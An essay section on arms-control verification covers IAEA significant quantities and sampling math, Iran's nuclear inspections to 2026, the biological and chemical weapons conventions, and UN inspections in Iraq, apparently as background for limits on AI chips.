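A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent of that isotope). For less enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture. Inspectors use the significant quantity as a unit of measurement, and a limit on AI chips would need a comparable unit.

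The time limits come from estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency calls this the conversion time. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives both sets of figures:

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
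| Pure compounds of these, or unused fuel containing them | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For these estimates, the agency's planners assumed that the state had already built every plant it needed in secret, practised with substitute metals, and assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They assumed this of every country, whatever they knew about it, according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

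Planners choose the detection probabilities in advance rather than deriving them from the time needed to make a weapon. They use 90 percent where they want a high chance of detection and 20 percent where they will accept a low one, and they usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. The 2001 glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", so the agency does not claim to know that 90 percent is the level that would deter a government from cheating.

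### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each declared to contain 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wants one significant quantity would have to empty ten of them and perhaps fill them with something else. An inspector who checks n of the N cans at random has a chance of about 1 − n/N of missing any particular empty can, and about (1 − n/N)^d of missing all d of them. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and solving for n gives the agency's formula:

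n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 100 cans, ten of them falsified, and a 90 percent chance of detection, β is 0.1. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.794, so n is 100 × (1 − 0.794), which rounds up to 21 cans. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by the agency statisticians Krieger and Burr, explains that the formula is an approximation. In this case, an exact calculation shows that 20 cans would be enough.

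The inspector's work depends heavily on the size of the diversion that the agency wants to catch:

| Amount the agency wants to catch | Cans a cheater must empty | Cans to check for 90% detection | Cans to check for 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 kg | 5 | 37 | 5 |
| 1 kg | 2 | 69 | 11 |

The calculation assumes that every can holds the average amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines this simplification. If some cans held a full kilogram, a cheater could take 8 kilograms from only eight of them. An inspector who checked 21 cans would then have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one of those eight, instead of about 92 percent.

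Inspectors must also recognise a falsified can when they check it. An empty can is easy to identify, but detecting that a small fraction is missing takes a precise measurement. A state could also borrow material from another plant to replace what is missing during an inspection, which the agency can counter by inspecting both plants at the same time.

### Sites that nobody declared

All these calculations start from the material that the state has declared. The agency assumes, in the worst case, that the state has a secret bomb workshop, but none of the agency's figures gives the chance of finding one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while accepting routine inspections at its declared sites. In *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report to the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that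 checking known sites dealt with only part of the problem, and probably not the most important part.

Secret enrichment plants can be small. Cochran quotes an estimate that a plant able to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and use less than 100 kilowatts. It would also leak very little uranium that could be detected from a distance.

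The agency responded with reforms that began in 1993 and led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. The host can ask for managed access to protect secrets. The protocol is voluntary. By about 2021 it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA.

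If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity in a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion. Krass's objection still applies, because finding no sign of a secret plant does not prove that none exists. For undeclared sites, the agency relies on expert judgement without a stated probability.

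When the agency concludes that a state has no secret plants, it relaxes the numerical goals. Such a state would need longer to make a bomb, so the agency can inspect its declared plants less often. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of ordinary power reactors, where inspections fall from four a year to one. This saves money, but if the conclusion is wrong, the agency will also be watching the declared material less closely.

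### Are the quantities too large?

In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the agency to cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their existing values. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) presents the group's case. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with a force of 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with 3 kilograms would have produced one kiloton, and that a skilled designer could get one kiloton from a single kilogram. The United States had tested bombs with one or two kilograms of plutonium as early as 1951.

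Bruno Pellaud, the head of the agency's safeguards department, answered that repeated reviews had given too little reason to change the figures. The reviewers had considered the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspection. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. The example of the cans supports this. An inspector who checks 21 cans has a 70 percent chance of catching a state that empties five, and a 38 percent chance if it empties only two.

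David Kyd, a spokesman for the agency, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that it was "in the hands of our member states", which set the benchmarks. He said lower figures could easily double the $68 million the agency then spent on inspections each year. The nuclear industry objected too. An official of the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels, which extracted plutonium from used fuel, said the change would make the business uneconomic.

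Some weapons experts wanted a smaller reduction. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested 4 kilograms of plutonium or somewhat less. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for its own purposes, and estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. Carson Mark, who had led bomb design at Los Alamos, opposed the lower standard because he doubted that terrorist groups could build a bomb with so little material.

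The critics were largely right about the physics, and Kyd more or less conceded the point. The agency defends the threshold by pointing to what its members will pay for, so even the most precise threshold in arms control is partly a political settlement.

### Are the goals fast enough, and does the agency meet them?

Cochran found it puzzling that the agency allowed itself a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could shape into bomb parts in seven to ten days. He thought seven to ten days was realistic, because Los Alamos had needed nine days at most to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But even detecting the loss within ten days would not solve the problem, because the agency's staff would still have to write a report and its board would have to take the matter to the UN Security Council. The 2025 slides from Nuclear Policy 101 still conclude that timely detection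 is impossible for these metals.

If no inspection could give enough warning, the alternative is to forbid the activity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recommends forbidding large plutonium and enrichment plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance of detecting any significant diversion. Such plants could allow a breakout so fast that, in Coe and Vaynman's model, no monitoring would deter it.

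According to Cochran, the agency also inspected less often than its own goals required, because it lacked money and some members resisted. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards increased about twentyfold between 1984 and 2019, while the budget for verification slightly more than doubled.

Plants that handle powders and liquids pose a different problem because they contain no separate items to count. Inspectors compare the material that enters with the material that leaves, and measurement errors add up. Cochran considered a small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel would contain about 800 kilograms of plutonium, of which 0.5 to 1 percent, or 4 to 8 kilograms, would typically be unaccounted for. That is up to one significant quantity. He thought a state could divert that much from a plant ten times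 larger in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it. Cameras and seals make this harder, but Cochran and Paine doubted that these measures could stop a careful plan by the plant's own operators.

### A year's warning from Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. American negotiators expressed their main demand as a breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. They wanted this to be at least a year, and estimated that in 2015 it was only two or three months.

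The agreement therefore limited Iran to enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, using 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Cochran quotes an estimate that producing 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. If each centrifuge did 0.8 to 1 unit of work a year, Iran would have needed 12 to 15 months to produce that amount from natural uranium. Starting with low-enriched uranium would have shortened the time, so the agreement also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas.

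The year was mainly meant to give governments time to respond, which the experts of 1977 had left out. Inspectors frequently visited the declared plants and would probably have noticed a breakout within weeks. Governments would then have had most of a year to negotiate, restore sanctions or prepare for war.

A breakout time calculated for known plants doesn't account for a secret one. Iran therefore agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of centrifuge parts for 20. To supply a secret plant, Iran would also have had to hide production of the concentrate and parts.

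The agreement also set a 24-day limit for access to suspect sites. If the agency asked to visit an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to settle the matter with it. If they did not settle it, a commission of the seven governments and the European Union had seven days to decide. Five of its eight votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. Iran then had three days to comply.

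Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, argued that Iran could clear out a small workshop in 24 days. The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, replied that traces of uranium would remain for much longer. He had a good precedent from 2003, when Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months while it renovated the building, and they still found enriched uranium there. But a state can design a bomb or test its explosives without uranium, so the 24-day deadline was probably short enough to expose secret enrichment but much less certain to expose work on the weapon itself. It was still stricter than the Additional Protocol, which sets no final date for resolving a dispute over access.

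Critics also objected that the limits were temporary. The cap on centrifuges was to last 10 years and the cap on the uranium stockpile 15 years. President Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that the breakout time could shrink almost to zero towards the end of those 15 years.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. The next day the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump complained that the agreement had expiry dates, did not limit missiles, and did not give inspectors an unqualified right to enter military sites. Only the last complaint concerned verification. As with SALT, better evidence of compliance would probably not have saved the agreement, because the new administration objected to what the agreement allowed.

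Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

### Inspection in Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

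In November 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the strikes had not hit. A second American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

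The agency's most serious concern is a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which it has been unable to check since the first strikes. At 60 percent, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026, the agency had not checked the stock for 17 months.

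Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran said it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed, but would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and wanted assurance that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned.

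The locations of Iran's main enrichment plants had been public for years, so the bombing does not show that inspectors supplied the targets. But to verify the uranium, inspectors would have to learn where it is, and Iran has reason to fear that the United States or Israel would then bomb it. This is an unusually direct form of the trade-off between transparency and security. Iran may also find it useful to keep its enemies guessing about how much uranium it could still turn into weapons.

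## Biological and chemical weapons, one ban with no inspection and one with a great deal

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons that spread disease but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans poisons such as nerve gas. Its inspectors visit military depots and private factories, and any member can demand a search of any site on another member's territory. Many of the same governments negotiated both treaties, and a few substances, such as ricin, fall under both.

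### Signing without a way to check

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The American programme had just succeeded after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes both superpowers' capabilities at the time as advanced. But American officials saw little military use for the weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the weather, and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it did not want to teach poorer countries that germs were a cheap substitute for them.

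Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons that summer, and its officials accepted that nobody could verify it in the usual sense. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons until March 1971. The treaty signed in April 1972 forbids developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

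In the mid-1970s, US officials argued in a State Department document about a possible chemical weapons treaty that the amount of verification should depend on how useful the weapons were, and on the risk from a violation compared with the gain from a ban. They called the biological convention's checks "minimal" and wanted more specific ones for chemical weapons.

The Coe–Vaynman model supports this reasoning up to a point. In the model, a deal needs no monitoring if the gain from cheating is smaller than what the deal saves the two sides. But the Americans had judged that gain by their own plans, and Soviet planners valued the weapons much more highly. The model also assumes that everyone sees the weapons once a secret programme succeeds. That is true of battleships, but a state can produce anthrax for years without anyone outside noticing. The United States still gave up very little by signing,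 since it had already decided to destroy its own stockpile.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 but kept expanding its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian drug-making organisation. The programme employed more than 65,000 people at over 50 sites, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report that the Washington research institute CSIS prepared with scientists from American drug and biotechnology companies.

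The first strong evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory. During the Cold War the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the Soviet Union had developed and produced biological weapons, but American officials could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

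Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who left for the United States that year, later wrote that he had long assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. His account suggests that inspections in the 1970s might have removed one Soviet reason for cheating, even if they had found nothing in the Soviet Union.

The convention's members did not punish Russia for the violation. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to inspect one another's sites, but the visits ended on bad terms in 1994. Ten years later, Russia had still not opened a few of its military laboratories.

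### The protocol and the American objections

In 1991 the United States blocked talks on inspections because it thought no international body could verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It agreed only to a scientific study, which examined 21 possible measures. The Clinton administration shared these doubts but thought greater openness might still deter violations. In 1995 negotiations began on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. Under this text, members would declare some of their biological facilities, inspectors would visit a random selection of those, and a member could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

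On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could fix it. His speech, reproduced in the US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), focused mainly on three objections.

One objection was that inspectors would probably find nothing. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. Members would declare only some of their facilities and inspectors would visit only some of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness". Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 and receives ten random visits a year to those. A weapons laboratory as likely as any other facility to be declared has a 0.1 percent chance of a visit each year. If the country has 50 such laboratories, the number of weapons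 sites the Soviet Union had, inspectors have about a 5 percent chance of visiting at least one in a year and roughly an even chance over 17 years, but they would still have to recognise it as a weapons laboratory.

The United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield reliable information. Ward (2004), who was Mahley's deputy until February 2001, writes in *The BWC Protocol* that a few kilograms of germs could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that the equipment to make them might fit in one room. A state would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate plant and grow large amounts from starter cultures within days. To meet the standard of adequate verification, monitors would therefore have to detect a very small violation in a very short time.

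Mahley's second objection concerned research on defences against biological attack, where the United States had the largest programme that any negotiating state had described. If members had to declare all such work, an enemy could learn what the defences did not cover, but if they could leave some of it out, a cheater could hide weapons research in the same gap. Secrecy may also have protected the United States from embarrassment. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American researchers had developed a small bomb for dispersing germs. The government said it was for defensive research, an explanation that American officials would probably not have accepted from Iran.

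The third objection was that inspectors might learn company secrets. They could estimate a drug's market from the size of a plant, or see how a company arranged its equipment for efficiency. The protocol let companies hide this information, but Mahley argued that a company that used this right often would look guilty, and that a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion.

### Replies and trial visits

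The European Union, which supported the protocol, conceded in a 1996 paper that inspectors on random visits were unlikely to find direct evidence of a weapons programme (quoted in Pearson 1997, *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*). But it argued that a cheater would prefer to work at a declared site, where it could explain its equipment and staff. Short-notice visits would make cheating there riskier and might reveal inconsistencies for a later investigation to follow up. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the 1972 convention, told Congress that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security, according to International Information Programs.

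Several governments tested the idea at real facilities and reported the results in 1996:

- Canada held a practice visit at a defence research establishment and found that comparing different records was the best way to resolve apparent discrepancies.
- Britain and Brazil visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo. The inspectors came to understand its work much better than they could have from its declaration, without harming its commercial interests.
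- Australia inspected a biotechnology company, where the team checked randomly chosen production records. It concluded that such inspections need not disrupt production or expose confidential information.

These trials are good evidence against the objection about company secrets. They are much weaker evidence against the objection about detection, because the hosts had volunteered and were not trying to hide a weapons programme. The Australians thought routine inspections would create a "substantial risk of discovery", but their trial could not measure that risk.

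The industry scientists in the CSIS report proposed a more demanding method. Inspectors would spend five days at a plant touring it, examining its collection of microbes, sampling a final product, interviewing staff and checking the records against one another. A plant that was only a front would probably not make commercial sense to people who had run real ones. The scientists counted 16 similarities between their plan and the inspections that American drug companies already accept from the Food and Drug Administration. They wanted trials to test the method. A 1999 law required the government to carry out trial inspections, but neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had done so, and the United States rejected inspection as unworkable without them.

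### Would the protocol have succeeded otherwise?

Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed Toth's text as the basis for a final decision when the United States rejected it. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway, because they required consensus and several governments wanted a much weaker protocol.

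Russia wanted the protocol to set amounts of each germ below which a facility would be presumed innocent. At first it also wanted to let only the Security Council, where it has a veto, authorise investigations. Russia and China opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks, a position that would have ruled out investigating a case like Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, and Iran would not accept any protocol unless it got its way on export controls. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to the earlier draft, which was full of unresolved passages.

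Ward had an interest in clearing his government of blame, but the demands he describes are in the negotiating record. A state could support Toth's text as a starting point and still insist on them. He also admits that the American government was divided from 1995 to 2000 over what it wanted, which made it harder to resist other states. The American rejection spared everyone else from revealing how far they would compromise. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, noted that Iran was among the harshest critics of the rejection, while China and India made no individual public comment.

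### Counting chemicals

Mahley explained why inspection suited chemical weapons better than biological ones. The main ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and it is economical to make them in only a limited number of places. Governments could require every such plant to be declared, and an undeclared one would be suspicious in itself. By contrast, Daley points out that a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents.

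Governments also wanted more assurance because they thought chemical weapons were useful. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of tonnes of them, and the use of poison gas in the Iran–Iraq War had shown that states were still willing to use them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare all their chemical weapons and former weapons plants, and to destroy them under inspection. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes in all, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. The convention also covers the civilian industry, which could make new weapons. It sorts chemicals into schedules according to how close they are to a weapon. Pearson sets out the amounts that trigger a declaration or make a site liable to routine inspection:

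| Chemicals | Site must declare above | Routine inspection above | Maximum frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and ricin | 100 g | 100 g | Not fixed in the treaty |
| Schedule 2, such as an ink ingredient that can be made into mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Two a year per site, within a national limit |
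| Other organic chemicals | 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, otherwise 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Two a year per site, within a national limit |

These thresholds leave room for cheating. A plant could make 25 tonnes of phosgene a year without having to declare it. Negotiators accepted this because lower limits would have covered many more ordinary factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has only about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

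### Why chemical companies agreed

Chemical companies helped to write the rules. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive, represented the American industry during the negotiations from 1978. American companies hosted trial inspections, which, according to CSIS, did much to persuade the industry and the government that the inspection methods were effective and tolerable. DESNZ, the British department now responsible for the treaty, records that the government consulted the industry intensively before the treaty took effect. Companies obtained written agreements for individual sites that limit what inspectors can see but guarantee them the access they need.

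They also had commercial reasons. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the American industry's trade association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. Most companies also wanted to avoid being associated with poison gas.

Drug companies had less reason than chemical companies to support inspection. The biological protocol did not threaten their exports, and much of their value lay in processes and microbes that an inspector might see. Their American trade association opposed routine visits. Carpenter, who later advised the industry scientists at CSIS, estimated that a chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 times as hard to verify as a nuclear treaty, and a biological treaty 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

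### The Senate vote

Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, was the convention's main opponent in the US Senate. He and his allies objected that Iraq, Libya and North Korea had not joined, that Russia had not yet ratified, and that the treaty would help hostile states obtain chemical technology. They also said nobody could verify it. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, had told the Senate in 1994 that he could not promise high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones.

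The critics proposed that the United States join only if its intelligence agencies had high confidence of detecting in time a militarily significant violation, which they defined as one tonne of chemical agent. The agencies could not meet this standard. Supporters replied that the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so it would have none whether it joined or not, and that membership would at least give it more information about other countries. Their reasoning resembles that of 1972, except that this treaty provided for inspectors.

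The Senate removed that condition and four others, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia. It approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Pakistan later demanded a national security exception to the biological protocol, much like the right Congress had already given the American president.

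### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on challenge inspections for all other sites. In 1984 the United States proposed that members should have no right to refuse one, the same "anytime, anywhere" approach it took in the missile talks. By 1991 it had retreated to managed access in the chemical talks too.

Under the final rules, a member requesting an inspection names the site and the suspected violation. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so. After the inspectors land, the host has 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site, where they can watch vehicles leaving, and up to 108 hours to let them in. They then have 84 hours to inspect the site. The host may put away documents, cover equipment, switch off computer screens and restrict the analysis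 of samples to chemicals the treaty covers. It may also limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. The 108-hour limit for granting access is much shorter than the 24 days that Iran later obtained for disputed nuclear sites.

Managed access worked well in practice exercises. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports the lessons of British trials at government facilities, including some with sensitive military information. The British concluded that they could allow some form of access to any building, however secret. They also found that inspectors became suspicious of a host who seemed too helpful. But the trials in various countries used teams of about ten people, and a large chemical complex might need many more.

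No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for one. Tucker cites fear of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources as reasons. Inspectors were also unlikely to find evidence as clear as a filled shell, and an inconclusive visit might make a guilty state look innocent.

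Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a different reason, that states do not demand inspections when the violator has a powerful protector. Yet a protector cannot easily stop an inspection, since it would need 30 other votes. It can much more easily block any action that follows, because serious cases go to the Security Council.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams had removed by the following June. But its government kept using chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found it responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2018 OPCW members gave the organisation the power to name attackers itself, and in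 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and attacked more targets with Britain and France in 2018. Detection therefore brought a response, but from three governments acting outside the treaty. A challenge inspection would have added little to the evidence by then. It might have been more useful earlier, when the OPCW was questioning gaps in Syria's declaration but had no proof of a hidden stock. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the old programme.

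The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, but this evidently did not end such attacks, since a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

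A laboratory does not have to declare a Schedule 1 chemical below 100 grams. An assassin needs far less than that, and routine inspections could not have found so small an amount. For a challenge inspection, inspectors would have needed to know which site to visit, and Russia would have had days to clean it up. The convention was much better suited to eliminating stockpiles meant for war.

### Biological verification since 2001

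In late 2001, soon after anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, the American government tried to end the biological weapons negotiations permanently. Other members kept the negotiating mandate legally in force, but for years governments discussed mainly national measures such as laboratory security.

Some states accepted visits voluntarily. In 2011, France proposed that members review one another's work. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the resulting exercises, in which governments invite others to examine documents or tour facilities. Germany opened its main military medical biodefence facility to other members in 2016, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Increasing transparency in biodefence*. Germany's example shows that a state can reveal something about its defences without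 revealing everything, although Germany chose what to show and had a smaller programme to protect than the United States.

The old complaint procedure still offers little verification. In 2022 Russia became the first member to use it, claiming to the Security Council that the United States was supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

A month later the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda. Littlewood (2023), in *The Ad Hoc Group in hindsight*, advised the group not to treat legally binding verification as the only alternative to doing nothing. In 2024 the diplomats leading the verification talks were still asking members what verification should mean, according to meeting reports by CBW Events (2024). In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an AI system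 to verify compliance with the convention, but gave no details. That December the working group failed to agree on a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

By the end of its session in August 2026, the group had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of its draft report, including almost all the passages on what future verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has five working days left before its mandate expires, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled them for 7 to 11 December. If the group reaches agreement, members will have settled which questions about verification to discuss next, but will still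 have to negotiate any inspections.

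## Iraq from 1991 to 2003, where no level of inspection satisfied both sides

Iraq accepted weapons inspectors in 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. The UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and would not lift these sanctions until Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had to declare all these weapons and missiles, and inspectors had to check its declarations. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

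In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two governments could have avoided the war if the inspections needed to prove the weapons were gone had not also endangered Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president.

### Weapons destroyed with and without witnesses

Inspectors eliminated most of Iraq's declared weapons before they left in December 1998. According to a UN panel's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999), UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agents. UNSCOM also had Iraq's main biological weapons plant destroyed. In February 1994, the IAEA removed the last material usable in a nuclear weapon.

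But Iraq had destroyed many other weapons in secret in 1991. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), traces this to Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, who advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew about. Iraq therefore got rid of most of the rest, along with the records that could have shown what happened to it. At one uranium enrichment laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium. Iraqi leaders expected the inspectors to find nothing and leave quickly, but Iraq had destroyed the evidence it would later need to show that it had disarmed.

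The plan nearly worked. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM reported in June 1995 that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes, and that the remaining gaps did not suggest an effort to hide weapons. UNSCOM still had no credible account of the biological programme.

### The defection of August 1995

On 7 August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan. He told inspectors and American intelligence officers that Iraq had put biological agents into missile warheads and that, after invading Kuwait, it had tried to build a nuclear bomb in six months. Saddam's officials worked out what else he might reveal. They packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there, so that Kamil would be blamed for hiding them.

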